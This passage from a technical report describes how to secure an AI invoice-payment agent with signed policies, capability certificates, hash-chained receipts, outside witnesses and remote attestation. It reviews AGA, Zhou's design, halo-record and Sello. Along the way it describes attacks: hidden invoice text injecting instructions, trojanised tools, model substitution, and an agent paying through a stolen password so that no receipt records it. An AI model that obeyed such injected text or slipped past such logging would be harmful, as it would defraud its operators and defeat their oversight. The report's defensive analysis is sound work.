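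A rule that requires proof of delivery would stop that fraud, but somebody has to think of the rule first. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), whose members develop large AI models, told NIST that agents need fixed controls combined with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". One such defence could be a second model that checks each invoice for anything odd. An invoice could mislead that model as well, so the company should let it hold payments for a person to review but never let it approve a payment that the rules refuse.

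## Signing governance artefacts and binding them to an agent

If somebody edits the policy file to change the $5,000 rule to $50,000, even a perfect enforcement point will apply the altered rule. The finance manager's signature on the policy protects against this only if the enforcement point can check that the policy has the expected signer, is meant for this agent and is the current version. The agent's tools, model and prompt need similar protection, because changing any of them can change what the agent does.

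### What to sign, and who can sign it

A signature on an artefact is worth only as much as the signer's knowledge of the subject or authority over it. For the invoice agent, the main artefacts and their best signers are:

| Artefact | Who could truthfully sign it | What the signer can't vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The finance manager, who has authority over payments | That the rules prevent fraud |
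| Tool list | The engineer who connected the tools, and each tool's maker for its own code | What a remote tool does with a request |
| System prompt | The employee who approved the wording | That the model follows it |
| Model identifier | The model's supplier, or the company's engineer if the company runs the model itself | That the model has no backdoor |
| Test report | The tester | How the agent behaves outside the tests |
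| Delegation | The person or agent passing on the authority | That the recipient uses it as intended |
| Human approval | The approver, for one exact payment | That the invoice is genuine |

When the manager signs a policy, a delegation or an approval, she is making a decision, so her signature on a $5,000 limit sets that limit. A signed model identifier or test report is a factual claim, and the signer can be wrong. If the model runs on its supplier's servers, the company knows only which model name it requested, so a statement about which model answered has to come from the supplier.

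A test report should include the digests of the model, prompt, tools and policy that the tester used. Otherwise somebody could attach a good report from day 1 to the agent the company is running on day 40. An approval should carry the approver's own signature over the exact payment, not just a signed note from the agent's software that somebody approved it.

### Sealing the invoice policy

Sealing an artefact means signing it so that any later change to its content shows. It starts with choosing one exact byte form, because a hash function treats an extra space or a different order of fields as a different text. RFC 8785, a standard for the JSON data format, removes such differences by sorting the fields, dropping unneeded spaces and writing each number in a single way. AIGovOps Foundation's *Reference Architecture Blueprint* pairs it with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. In this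 form, the manager's four lines might become one:

```
{"agent":"invoice-agent","approval_above_cents":500000,"pay_only":"approved-suppliers","valid_days":90}
```

The policy contains only the name of the supplier list, so its digest doesn't change if a clerk adds the thief's account to the list. The company could put a digest of the list into the policy, but the manager would then have to sign the policy again for every new supplier. It is probably easier for whoever checks the suppliers' bank accounts to sign the list separately. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, made a related proposal to NIST. Wallsten and Lam summarise it as "Data Nutrition Labels" that record where data came from.

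The manager's computer hashes the line, giving a digest that can be called D1, and adds the details that the enforcement point will need:

```
Artefact:   payment policy
Agent:      spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent
Issuer:     finance manager
Version:    1
Valid:      day 1 to day 90
Policy:     D1
Signature:  the manager's, over all the lines above
```

Each line prevents a particular abuse. Without the agent's name, somebody could load the invoice agent with a policy properly signed for another agent, such as one that buys machinery and has a $50,000 limit. Without a signed expiry date, anyone could extend the policy.

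The version number prevents a rollback. Suppose the manager signs version 2 with an $8,000 limit for a busy month, then version 3 with the limit back at $5,000. An intruder who restores version 2 has a file with a genuine signature, and its dates may still be valid. The enforcement point can reject version 2 only if it has recorded that it already accepted version 3, and the intruder can't reset that record.

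To tie the policy more tightly to the agent, the company can put a digest of the whole signed artefact in the agent's certificate. The bank can then see from the certificate which policy the company has assigned to the agent, but not whether the enforcement point is applying it. If certificates last an hour, as SPIRE's do by default, the agent's certificate will contain the digest of a new policy version within an hour. A company with longer-lived certificates would have to replace them each time the policy changed.

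Before the first payment, the enforcement point verifies the manager's signature using a public key it obtained separately. It then checks the agent's name, the version and the dates, hashes the rules it has loaded, and compares the result with D1. During the run it repeats the comparison, ideally before every call. It should hash the rules in memory, because the file on disk may differ.

Fixing one exact byte form is difficult. Attested Intelligence's *AGA-mcp-server*, the documentation for a product that signs agents' records, reports that the company's own checking programs sort certain rare characters differently, so the same file can pass in JavaScript and fail in Go and Python. The company also found that a file could contain the same field twice, with a forged value first and the signed value second. Its programs used the second value and accepted the file, but a person reading from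 the top would see the forged one. A policy that gave the limit twice could mislead an auditor in the same way, so the enforcement point should refuse any file that repeats a field.

### When $5,000 becomes $50,000

Suppose that on day 30 somebody adds a zero, turning `500000` into `5000000`. The new line has a different digest, D2, which will typically differ from D1 in about half of its 256 bits. Correcting a spelling mistake would alter the digest just as much, so somebody has to compare the two texts to see how serious the change was.

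The enforcement point finds that D2 doesn't match the signed D1. If the intruder also replaces D1 with D2 in the signed artefact, the manager's signature no longer verifies. If he signs the new artefact with his own key, the enforcement point rejects it because it accepts only the manager's key.

The enforcement point should then stop payments, save the altered file as evidence and alert the manager. However, anyone who can edit the file can now halt the company's payments. If the enforcement point still holds an intact copy of version 1, it can keep applying that copy while someone investigates. It should never adopt the altered rules just because they are the only ones on the disk.

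If the company checks only once an hour, up to 25 tool calls, or two or three invoices, could go through under the false limit. An intruder who restores the original file before the next check would leave no mismatch to find. Hashing such a short text takes microseconds, so the company has little reason not to check before every call.

If the manager wants the higher limit, she signs version 2 on a screen that shows her the amount, not just a digest. The certificate server puts the new digest into the agent's next certificate, and the enforcement point stops accepting version 1. The company should also repeat the tests, because the old report covers an agent that needed approval for a $40,000 payment.

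Some designs avoid re-signing by forbidding changes. *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) proposes Aegis, which binds each agent to a sealed, immutable policy. Nobody can then loosen the limit on day 30, but if the policy really can't change, the manager can't tighten it either without setting up a new agent.

### Attested Governance Artifacts

The Attested Governance Artifacts protocol (AGA) combines many of these steps. Attested Intelligence publishes it as open-source software that works with tools connected through MCP. Its documentation has become much more cautious. *AGA MCP Server*, which covers version 2.0.0, claims that the software addresses all 12 threat categories in an industry paper on MCP security. The company describes version 3.6.6 as a reference implementation "before independent pilot validation" and advises people to try it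 only in isolation and with made-up data.

To seal an artefact, an administrator calls `attest_subject` and supplies the content to protect, such as the invoice agent's configuration. The administrator can add evidence, such as a test report, and a baseline for the agent's behaviour that specifies which tools it may use, how often, and which sequences of calls are forbidden. The software records a digest of the content, signs the artefact with Ed25519, and then loads it into the portal, AGA's name for its policy enforcement point. People decide in advance how the portal should respond to a violation, so the model does not choose the response.

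Another function, `measure_integrity`, hashes the current content, compares it with the sealed reference and signs a receipt for the result. The version 2.0.0 documentation gives possible measurement intervals from 10 milliseconds to an hour. If the configuration contained the $50,000 limit, the digests would differ, and the portal could cut the agent off from the network or quarantine it.

A company can also withdraw an artefact during a run, but the portal stops the agent only at the next measurement. Similarly, in version 3.6.6, an artefact's authority ends only when a measurement is taken after the expiry time, because nothing checks the time on a schedule. If the invoice agent's last measurement was on day 89 and nobody requests another, the artefact is still active on day 91. The company would therefore need its own timer. The exported evidence doesn't record the stop at expiry, so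 an auditor couldn't use it to confirm that the stop took place.

If the invoice agent delegates work to the reader, AGA derives a second artefact for the reader from the invoice agent's artefact. The new artefact can narrow the original authority but never widen it. OAuth token exchange permits this limit but doesn't guarantee it. AGA also blocks delegation from an expired artefact.

When an agent makes a sequence of calls that its behavioural baseline forbids, the software by default records the sequence but doesn't block it, so the word "enforcement" overstates the protection. Attested Intelligence labels this function with NIST-2025-0035, the docket number under which NIST collected comments on agent security until 9 March 2026. The company had that docket in mind, but the label doesn't mean that NIST has assessed the function.

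A separate program, `aga-proxy`, decides on individual tool calls. It sits between the agent and its tools, hashes its policy file, and signs that digest into each receipt. Starting the proxy with the $50,000 file would produce receipts with D2, and an auditor who held the manager's signed D1 could spot the change. But the documentation doesn't describe the proxy checking a manager's signature on the file before using it, so the change would apparently be detected only afterwards.

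The proxy also couldn't enforce the invoice policy by itself, because none of its documented rules compares an amount with $5,000. They cover which tools the agent may call, how many calls it may make per minute, which file paths it may use and which text patterns to block. The company would need a policy engine such as Cedar to check the amount, and could use AGA to seal the engine's rules.

AGA's software library can combine Ed25519 with ML-DSA-65, a newer algorithm designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, but the proxy still signs with Ed25519 alone. JACS, the signed-message project, uses a stronger variant, ML-DSA-87. According to *AGA-mcp-server*, an entry in Glama's software directory, AGA's code has a permissive licence, but its protocol is the subject of a US patent application, number 19/433,835.

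### A certificate that covers the agent's tools

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) designs a certificate that becomes invalid when the agent's tools change. An earlier design, BAID, ties an agent's identity to a digest of its program. Zhou objects that this digest stays the same when the agent gains a web browser.

Zhou proposes three requirements:

- Capability integrity: the agent's identity covers its model and every tool it can use, and any change to them invalidates its credentials until a person or organisation authorises it again.
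- Behavioural verifiability: someone else can check that the agent ran the model it was supposed to run.
- Interaction auditability: exchanges between agents, and between agents and people, leave records that show tampering.

For the first requirement, Zhou extends the ordinary certificate format. The invoice agent's certificate would look roughly like this:

```
Agent:          invoice agent
Issuer:         finance manager
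Public key:     the agent's
Model:          supplier, name, version
Tools:          one digest covering the whole tool list
Limits:         access tier, delegation depth, allowed models, call rate
Repeatability:  full, statistical or none
Valid:          day 1 to day 90
Signature:      the manager's
```

The repeatability line states how closely a second run of the model should match the first, which matters for checking by replay. The tool digest is

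```
H_cert = SHA-256(canonical(id, version, h, permissions, for every tool))
```

where `h` is a digest of the tool's source code. For a closed-source tool, `h` covers only the public description: its name, its version and the format of its requests.

When the agent requests access to the bank, the verifier first checks the chain of signatures back to an issuer it trusts and confirms that each certificate grants no more than the one above it. It then hashes the agent's current tool list and refuses access unless the hash equals `H_cert`. Next, it compares the sensitivity of the bank credential with the agent's access tier. Finally, it checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

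If somebody gives the invoice agent a browser on day 40, the current digest no longer equals `H_cert`, and the agent loses access to the bank until the manager signs a new certificate. The digest excludes conversations, memories and users' instructions, because otherwise the agent would need a new certificate after every invoice.

However, the certificate has no field for the system prompt, so the line telling the agent to trust account numbers in suppliers' e-mails could appear on day 40 without changing the digest. The certificate covers the $5,000 limit only if the company writes it into the payment tool's permissions. A company adopting this design would probably want to add digests of the prompt and the policy.

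The verifier has to see the whole tool list to compute the digest, but the company may not want to show it to the bank. Zhou offers a second version based on BBS+ signatures, which let the agent prove that its certificate is genuine and meets certain conditions without revealing the certificate's other contents. For example, the agent could prove that its model is on an approved list without naming the model. In Zhou's measurements, the ordinary check takes 97 microseconds and the private one 13.8 milliseconds. Over 18,000 calls, the ordinary check would take about two seconds in total and the private one about four minutes, and either would be acceptable for paying invoices.

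### The 12 attacks

Zhou lists 12 attacks and matches each to the requirements that counter it. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Attack | Invoice example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent capability escalation | The agent gains a browser after certification | Capability integrity |
| 2. Model substitution | An intruder swaps in an altered model | Behavioural verifiability |
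| 3. Tool trojanisation | The payment tool keeps its name and version but runs new code | Capability integrity |
| 4. Phantom delegation | The agent issues the reader a certificate for more authority than it holds | Capability integrity |
| 5. Chain forgery | A thief invents certificates that seem to lead back to the manager | Capability integrity |
| 6. Depth overflow | Sub-agents keep creating further sub-agents | Capability integrity |
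| 7. Credential collusion | Two agents with low access combine their credentials to reach the bank | Capability integrity |
| 8. Evidence tampering | An administrator edits the record of day 12 | Interaction auditability |
| 9. Blame shifting | The reader's output and the agent's payment show different account numbers, and the company disputes which agent was at fault | Behavioural verifiability and interaction auditability |
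| 10. Knowledge poisoning | A hidden sentence in an invoice corrupts the agent's output | Interaction auditability |
| 11. Cascading hijack | The hidden sentence also affects later steps | Interaction auditability |
| 12. Output exfiltration | The agent's report contains a link that leaks data | Behavioural verifiability |

Six of the attacks have no defence without capability integrity, three have none without behavioural verifiability, and four have none without interaction auditability. Zhou therefore concludes that an agent must meet all three requirements. This follows from the table, but Zhou chose both the attacks and the defences, so the table doesn't show that the list of attacks is complete.

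Some of these defences also help only after the damage is done. Attacks 10 and 11 include the thief's hidden sentence. The certificate stays valid and the $4,800 still leaves the account, but Zhou's design keeps records that let an investigator find where the sentence came in.

The defence against attack 12 looks doubtful. Zhou expects a rerun of the model to produce a harmless report, which would expose the harmful one. That works if somebody altered the report after the model wrote it. But if a hidden sentence in the input led the model to write the harmful link, a rerun with the same input should produce the link again.

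Zhou tested seven attack scenarios with live models in groups of 5 to 20 agents, and reports that the system detected all seven in real time with no false alarms. Zhou checked nine structural attacks with automated software tests, and three behavioural ones by tracing recorded attacks afterwards. As with AGA, the system's designer ran these tests.

### Bad rules, changed tools and stolen keys

Both designs will accept a bad policy if its signature is valid. If the manager types the extra zero herself and signs without noticing, D2 is the correct digest and every later comparison will succeed. A smaller mistake can disable a rule. In version 3.6.2 of AGA's proxy, a rule under the misspelt name `denied_pattern` blocked nothing, and the proxy gave no warning. Writing `"false"` in quotation marks, where the proxy required a plain `false`, allowed the tool that the policy was supposed to forbid.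 The proxy would still have included either file's digest in its signed receipts. To catch such mistakes, the company has to test the policy before anyone signs it, for example by attempting a payment that the rule should refuse.

A remote tool is harder to check. Suppose the invoice agent gets suppliers' account numbers from an outside look-up service. On day 50, an intruder changes the service so that it returns the thief's number for Harbour Paper. The service's name, version and request format stay the same, so for a closed-source tool neither `h` nor `H_cert` changes. This is attack 3 from Zhou's list, and the defence fails against it. Publishing the service's source code wouldn't be enough, because the company can't tell from a digest of that code whether the remote server is running it.

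A digest catches a changed description, including the case the OpenID Foundation warned about, where an initially harmless MCP server later sends new instructions to the model. To catch a change in what a tool returns, the company has to check the answers, for example by comparing account numbers with its own supplier list.

The comparison also depends on who supplies the content being compared. AGA's `measure_integrity` function hashes whatever content its caller supplies. If the agent is the caller, compromised software could submit a saved copy of the original configuration while running a different one. In the private version of Zhou's certificate, the agent computes the digest of its own tools, so it could likewise use an old list. A program outside the agent should collect the configuration and tool list, though the company then has to trust that program.

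Whoever holds the manager's private key can sign a $50,000 policy, a list of tools or an approval, and the enforcement point will accept it. Zhou's analysis excludes this threat by assuming that an attacker can take over agents but not the people or organisations that certify them. Until version 3.6.5, AGA's `aga-proxy` could pass the setting that held its signing key to the tool server it started, which could then have forged receipts for its own calls. Attested Intelligence has fixed this leak, but warns that the fix doesn't protect the key from other programs that can read the same files.

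The company should also check who can call the sealing function and make sure the invoice agent cannot. According to Attested Intelligence's documentation, Claude can seal artefacts in response to ordinary requests once it is connected to the AGA server. If the invoice agent had the same access, an attacker could hide a sentence in an invoice telling it to seal a configuration with a higher limit, and the server would apparently sign and load it.

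The manager's key is safer on a separate device that shows her what she is about to sign. For a change as large as raising the limit from $5,000 to $50,000, the enforcement point could also require a second signature from someone outside her department. A thief would then need both keys, and the second signer could notice if the manager had mistyped the limit.

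## Records of actions that outsiders can verify

A signed policy can show which rules applied on day 12, but not what the invoice agent did under them. For that, an auditor would turn to the agent's log, which is often an ordinary text file with lines like this:

```
day 12, 10:03   pay Harbour Paper   $4,800   account ending 2291   allowed
```

If the thief's account ends in 2291, anyone who can write to the log file can hide the theft by replacing those digits with the last four of Harbour Paper's usual account. This could be an administrator or a misled agent with write access. If an outside vendor runs the agent, the vendor also decides what goes into the log and how long to keep it. In *Show HN*, a forum post by brian_kuan, the developer of the recording tool halo-record calls this a conflict of interest.

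### A receipt for each decision

A receipt is a signed record of one action or one decision about an action. It has fixed fields instead of free text. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight, which for the payment to the thief might read as follows, under rules that check only the supplier's name:

```
Intent:      pay Harbour Paper $4,800, account ending 2291
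Policy:      payment policy, version 1: allowed
Approval:    none required
Execution:   the exact request sent to the bank
Effects:     the bank's reply
Context:     digest of invoice 417; live system
Code:        digests of the agent's program and tools
Delegation:  no other agent involved
```

The context field would lead an investigator to the invoice with the white text, if the company had kept it. A difference between intent and execution would show that something changed the payment after the model proposed it. The researchers deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, because it varies between models and versions and may contain private or proprietary material. The receipts for the $9,600 invoice would therefore show two payments of $4,800, but not why the model split the payment.

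Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of the policy field returned just that entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incident and the searches, and they compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature audit product.

Some receipts record less than their wording suggests. According to Attested Intelligence, a receipt marked "PERMITTED" in AGA records that the portal allowed an action, not that the action was carried out. If the portal permits a payment and the bank then rejects it, the receipt still reads "PERMITTED".

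### Chaining the receipts

Signing each receipt separately doesn't stop somebody from deleting one, so most designs also link them in a hash chain. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed instructions on agents, uses this formula:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || r(i) )
```

Here r(i) is receipt number i without its own hash, h(i-1) is the hash stored with the receipt before it, H is the hash function and || joins two strings. The first receipt has no predecessor, so halo-record uses a row of 64 zeros, as PyPI's *halo-record*, the tool's documentation page, explains. Three of the agent's receipts would give this chain:

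```
h1 = H( zeros || "look up Harbour Paper" )
h2 = H( h1    || "pay $4,800 to account ending 2291" )
h3 = H( h2    || "file invoice 417 as paid" )
```

If an administrator changes the number 2291 in the second receipt, hashing that receipt no longer produces the stored hash, h2. The administrator can replace h2 with the new hash, but then the third receipt fails verification because its hash, h3, was computed from the old h2. If the administrator also replaces h3, every link verifies again, and only someone with a copy of the old h3 can detect the change. Deleting the third receipt is even easier because no later receipt refers to it.

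Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these weaknesses by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Their full system groups every 100 receipts into a Merkle tree, chains the roots together and stores each new root outside the operator's control.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and trees | Roots also stored outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a receipt | 9 of 10 caught | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
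| Delete a receipt | 9 of 10 caught | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two receipts | 10 of 10 caught | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep two versions of the log | None caught | None caught | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone never caught a second version of the log, because each version is internally consistent. It caught every edit and deletion except changes to the last receipt, but the forger in those tests must not have rebuilt the chain, because a rebuilt chain passes every check. The trees caught changes to the last receipt because the test still had the digests saved when each batch closed. A forger who could also rewrite those digests would pass the checks in the second column.

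Recording took the full system a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per receipt, so all 18,000 receipts would take less than a second of computing and about 9 MB of storage.

### One receipt among 18,000

The bank might ask for proof that receipt 2,230, the payment to the thief, is in the log. With the chain alone, the company would have to hand over the 15,770 receipts that follow it, about 8 MB of mostly irrelevant records.

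An operator that builds a Merkle tree over all its receipts can prove that one of them is in the log by handing over that receipt and an inclusion proof. For a log of 16,385 to 32,768 receipts, the tree has fifteen levels, so the proof contains at most 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes. Proof size grows much more slowly than the log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which 3 KB of proof is enough for 80 million events.

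But if the company rebuilt the tree this morning and then sent the bank the new root, a forged receipt would pass too.

### An outside witness

A witness fixes this by regularly storing two numbers, the count of receipts and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* stresses that the witness must be outside the operator's control. The invoice company's bank could do the job, with notes like these:

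```
End of day 11:   2,200 receipts, latest hash A
End of day 12:   2,400 receipts, latest hash B
End of day 13:   2,600 receipts, latest hash C
```

Without those notes, an operator could erase day 12 from the log. He would delete receipts 2,201 to 2,400, link the first receipt of day 13 to the last one of day 11, and recompute the remaining 15,600 hashes, which takes about a second. If the receipts are signed, he can sign them again because the key is on his own server. On day 90 he would present a log of 17,800 receipts in which every link and signature is valid.

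The bank's notes expose him. Receipt 2,200 still has hash A, but the receipt now in position 2,400 comes from day 13, and its hash isn't B. He could invent 200 harmless receipts to restore the count, but he couldn't make the last one's hash match B. Stopping the notes wouldn't help much either, because the bank would notice.

Readers of Kuan's post objected to the claim, repeated in halo-record's documentation, that a chain held by its operator proves nobody edited it. They correctly pointed out that whoever holds the chain can edit a record and recompute the hashes after it, so the claim holds only for records that a witness has already covered. One reader added that no well-known organisation hosts a witness. Kuan agrees that an outside witness is needed and intends to fund his project by selling one. A witness that the vendor runs itself gives its customers no assurance.

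The longer the gap between entries in the outside record, the more an intruder can rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root to a public blockchain after every 100 receipts, which the invoice agent would take four hours to produce at 25 calls an hour. At their projected prices, 180 roots would cost about $1,240 on Ethereum but only 41 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing after every ten receipts would shorten the gap to 24 minutes and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $4.

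A blockchain is worth using mainly when the two parties in a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. The researchers say a pre-agreed log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties with an existing relationship. The invoice company and its bank have a contract, so they could name the log or authority there. *Mandato* proposes timestamps from a qualified provider, which have a presumption of integrity under EU rules.

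### Public logs and SCITT

A witness that only stores numbers doesn't check anything until somebody brings it the log. An individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force requires the witness to verify that each new root extends the previous one, countersign it, and publish the signature where the log's operator can't remove it. An operator who deleted day 12 and rebuilt the chain would then fail to get the next countersignature, so the company could find out before day 90.

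Countersigned roots of this kind can support a transparency log, an append-only public or shared record that outsiders can check for tampering. Most such logs are modelled on Certificate Transparency. In June 2026, the IETF published a general design from its SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) working group, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026). An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to the log and returns a proof of entry. SCITT documents use "receipt" to mean this proof, not a record of an agent's action.

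SCITT is meant for all kinds of supply chains and doesn't specify what a record of a tool call should contain. According to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), no working group draft covered agents' tool calls as of May 2026. Individuals have submitted their own drafts. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists one for agent session receipts, and IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) names several competitors and acknowledges that chaining records, signing them and checking them offline are not new. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so the IETF's name on one isn't an endorsement.

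### Actions that nobody recorded

Witnesses and public logs can't reveal an action that produced no receipt. If the agent finds the manager's bank password and pays the thief through the bank's website, the payment bypasses the enforcement point, which writes no receipt. That evening, the witness stores the correct count and latest hash of a log that doesn't include the theft.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better cryptography can't close this gap. In one possible history of the 90 days, the agent makes 1,800 payments, all within policy, and the log has a receipt for each. In another, it makes the same 1,800 payments and one more, to the thief, which leaves no receipt. The receipts, signatures and witness's notes are identical in both cases. An auditor who has nothing else must reach the same verdict in both, and so can't soundly confirm that every payment followed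 the policy.

Halo-record and *Mandato* provide only evidence that nobody removed receipts after the last outside note, but both claim completeness. Halo-record's documentation says that a witness provides completeness, and the program's check prints a "completeness verdict". *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Attested Intelligence warns that a verified bundle of receipts doesn't show that the software recorded every action.

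Receipts can also be lost by accident. AGA keeps its chain in memory, so a restart at the end of day 40 would destroy 8,000 of the invoice agent's receipts unless somebody had exported them.

Outsiders can check an agent's log against a second record that neither the agent nor its operator writes. For payments, the bank statement already is such a record. An auditor compares it with the receipts in the log. A payment with no receipt means the log is incomplete, and a receipt with no payment means the payment failed or somebody invented the receipt. Zhao describes a preprint called *Hearsay* in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

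Even an outside record may not show who acted. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log contains three e-mails but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. A bank's record of a payment would leave the same doubt if a manager and an agent shared a login.

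Disproving a claim about an agent is much easier than proving it. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every payment above $5,000 that its agent made. One $9,600 payment missing from a complete approval log disproves the claim. Proving it requires matching every payment above $5,000 on the bank statement with an approval. If the company lost an hour of the approval log, Zhao would call a payment from that hour undecidable, since a missing record doesn't show that nobody approved it. This is a sensible rule for auditors, though Zhao's example is a teaching case and nobody has tested the method on a real agent.

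The bank statement covers only about 1,800 of the 18,000 calls. Most of the others, such as looking up a supplier or filing a result, reach only the company's own systems, so an outside auditor has no independent record of them.

### Who signs the receipt

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, in which the agent and the enforcement service both sign. Before the $9,600 payment, the service checks the agent's delegated authority, the manager's signed rules and the bank's description of the action, including whether anyone can reverse it. The delegated authority allows the payment, but the manager's rules require a review. The service applies the strictest result, so it holds the payment for a person to review.

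The service then writes a receipt containing the request, the version of each set of rules, the three answers and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, then the service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor can later fetch the same versions of the rules, repeat the decision and compare the result.

The agent's signature makes it harder for the service to invent a request, as long as the service can't use the agent's key. The signature adds little if one company controls both keys. The service writes the receipt before the payment, so the receipt can't show what the bank did. Kaul and colleagues also assume that no action bypasses the service. They have designed a benchmark but haven't yet published any measurements.

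With halo-record, the operator keeps an unsigned record of tool calls. One added line of Python starts the recorder. For each call, it hashes the arguments, writes a redacted summary, adds the previous record's hash, puts everything into a fixed byte form and hashes that. Anyone can check the file without a key, but it doesn't prove who produced it, since anyone could have.

The recorder runs inside the agent's own process, so an attacker who takes over that process can switch it off or feed it false entries. Its overhead is probably close to the 48 microseconds that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, since both are Python programs that hash each record with SHA-256. Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

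Figuera gives the signing key to the service that receives the agent's request, because that service sees the request and the agent doesn't control it. For payments, that service is the bank. The protocol, called Sello, has five steps:

1. The agent presents a token that contains the company's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers the key, so nobody can substitute another.
2. The bank checks the token and makes or refuses the payment.
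3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt for the company, signs the encrypted version with its own key and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. The company finds the receipt using a digest of the token, checks the log's proof and the bank's signature, and decrypts it.

A misled agent or a dishonest administrator can't forge such a receipt without the bank's key. If somebody steals that key, the company judges each receipt by when it entered the log, because a thief could backdate the receipt but not its log entry.

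On a laptop, creating a receipt on the bank's side took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and checking it on the company's side took 0.28 milliseconds. The receipt itself was 467 bytes. If every service the agent calls used Sello, 18,000 receipts would take about 8 seconds to create and 5 to check. Figuera measured this with a simulated log, so the figures exclude network time.

Sello's receipts still don't form a complete record. An action that doesn't go through a participating service leaves no receipt, and a service could conspire with the operator to issue false ones. The log's keeper could also return ten matching receipts and withhold ten others, and the proofs for the ten it returned would still be valid. To guard against withheld receipts, the company could download the whole log, ask services to publish in several logs, or use a log whose keeper signs a promise that the answer is complete.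 Sello doesn't yet specify such a promise.

Searching by token would also be awkward for a long-running agent. If the invoice agent got a new token every five minutes of an eight-hour day, it would use 8,640 tokens in 90 days, and the company would have to keep a digest of each one to find its receipts.

The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems could refuse to settle with services that don't issue them. Until then, a company can get part of the benefit by comparing its own receipts with bank statements.

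### Private data in shared records

The witness needs only a count and a hash. Auditors and public logs need more, but the company may not want to show them its suppliers' account numbers. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with hashes and lets the company reveal the originals later. This limits how much personal data the record holds, as EU data-protection law requires. As with the policy lines the manager held back, the company should add a secret random string to each value before hashing it, because a computer can try all 100 million eight-digit account numbers within minutes. The company also has to keep the string to prove the number later.

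Halo-record redacts secrets and personal data from its summaries by matching their usual formats, so an account number in an unusual format could end up in a summary.

Encryption lets the company disclose one receipt at a time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the software derives a separate key for each receipt's contents from a key for the batch. If an auditor asks about invoice 417, the company can hand over the keys for that invoice's ten or so receipts and keep the rest encrypted. Anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can decrypt all 100 receipts in the batch.

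If a receipt stays closed, the auditor can confirm only that it exists and that nobody has changed it since the last outside note. The tool's name and the time are still readable, so the auditor can see that the agent made two payments on day 12, but not whether either exceeded $5,000, whether both were for the same invoice or whether the money went to a listed account. To test the manager's rules, the auditor needs the contents of every payment receipt, not just the ones the company chooses to open.

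Sello has a similar trade-off. Outsiders can't read the encrypted receipts in the public log, but they can see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token. This lets them count the agent's calls to its bank. The company can read the receipts, but they normally contain only digests of the request and the reply. After the theft, the company could hash the request in the agent's own log and find that the hash doesn't match the bank's digest. That would show that the agent's log is false, but the company would still have to ask the bank where the money went.

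The company also has to keep the keys and the encrypted contents for as long as it may need the evidence. If it loses them, the chain still proves that a receipt existed, but nobody can read it.

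## Proving which software and model ran

A signed receipt is only as reliable as the program that signed it, and an administrator at the invoice company could replace the enforcement point with an altered version. To detect this, the bank needs evidence about the program from a source the administrator doesn't control, such as the processor. To check which model ran, an auditor can also rerun the model on the same input or ask for a mathematical proof.

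### Remote attestation step by step

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, define the roles in remote attestation. The document is informational and sets no binding standard, but it gives makers of different products a shared vocabulary. In the invoice example, the roles could go to these parties:

| Role | Who has it | Task |
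|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the enforcement point | Measures its software and sends signed evidence |
| Endorser | The processor's manufacturer | Vouches for the key that signs the evidence |
| Reference value provider | The engineer who built the enforcement point | Supplies the digest of the approved program |
| Verifier | A checking service that the bank trusts | Compares the evidence with the approved values |
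| Relying party | The bank | Decides whether to accept payments |

The process starts with measurement. As the server boots, each layer of software hashes the next before running it. In one of RFC 9334's examples, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The chain can continue up to an application such as the enforcement point. No program measures itself, because a tampered program could report a false digest. Nothing measures the first layer, so the bank has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. In a trusted execution environment, the processor measures what it loads into the isolated area, so the bank doesn't have to trust the operating system outside it.

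The processor then signs the measurements with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The report should also contain a random number that the bank has just sent, so that the company can't reuse an old report, and a digest of a public key that the enforcement point created inside the isolated area. The matching private key never leaves that area, so the bank can attribute any receipt signed with it to the measured program. Without that digest, the report would show only that the approved program was running somewhere, and a different program could have signed the receipts.

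Next, the verifier checks the processor's signature and compares the measurements with the approved values. Suppose the approved enforcement point has the digest E1 and the administrator's version has E2. The verifier's result reports that E2 isn't on its list. The company can collect this result and show it to the bank, or the bank itself can send the evidence to the verifier.

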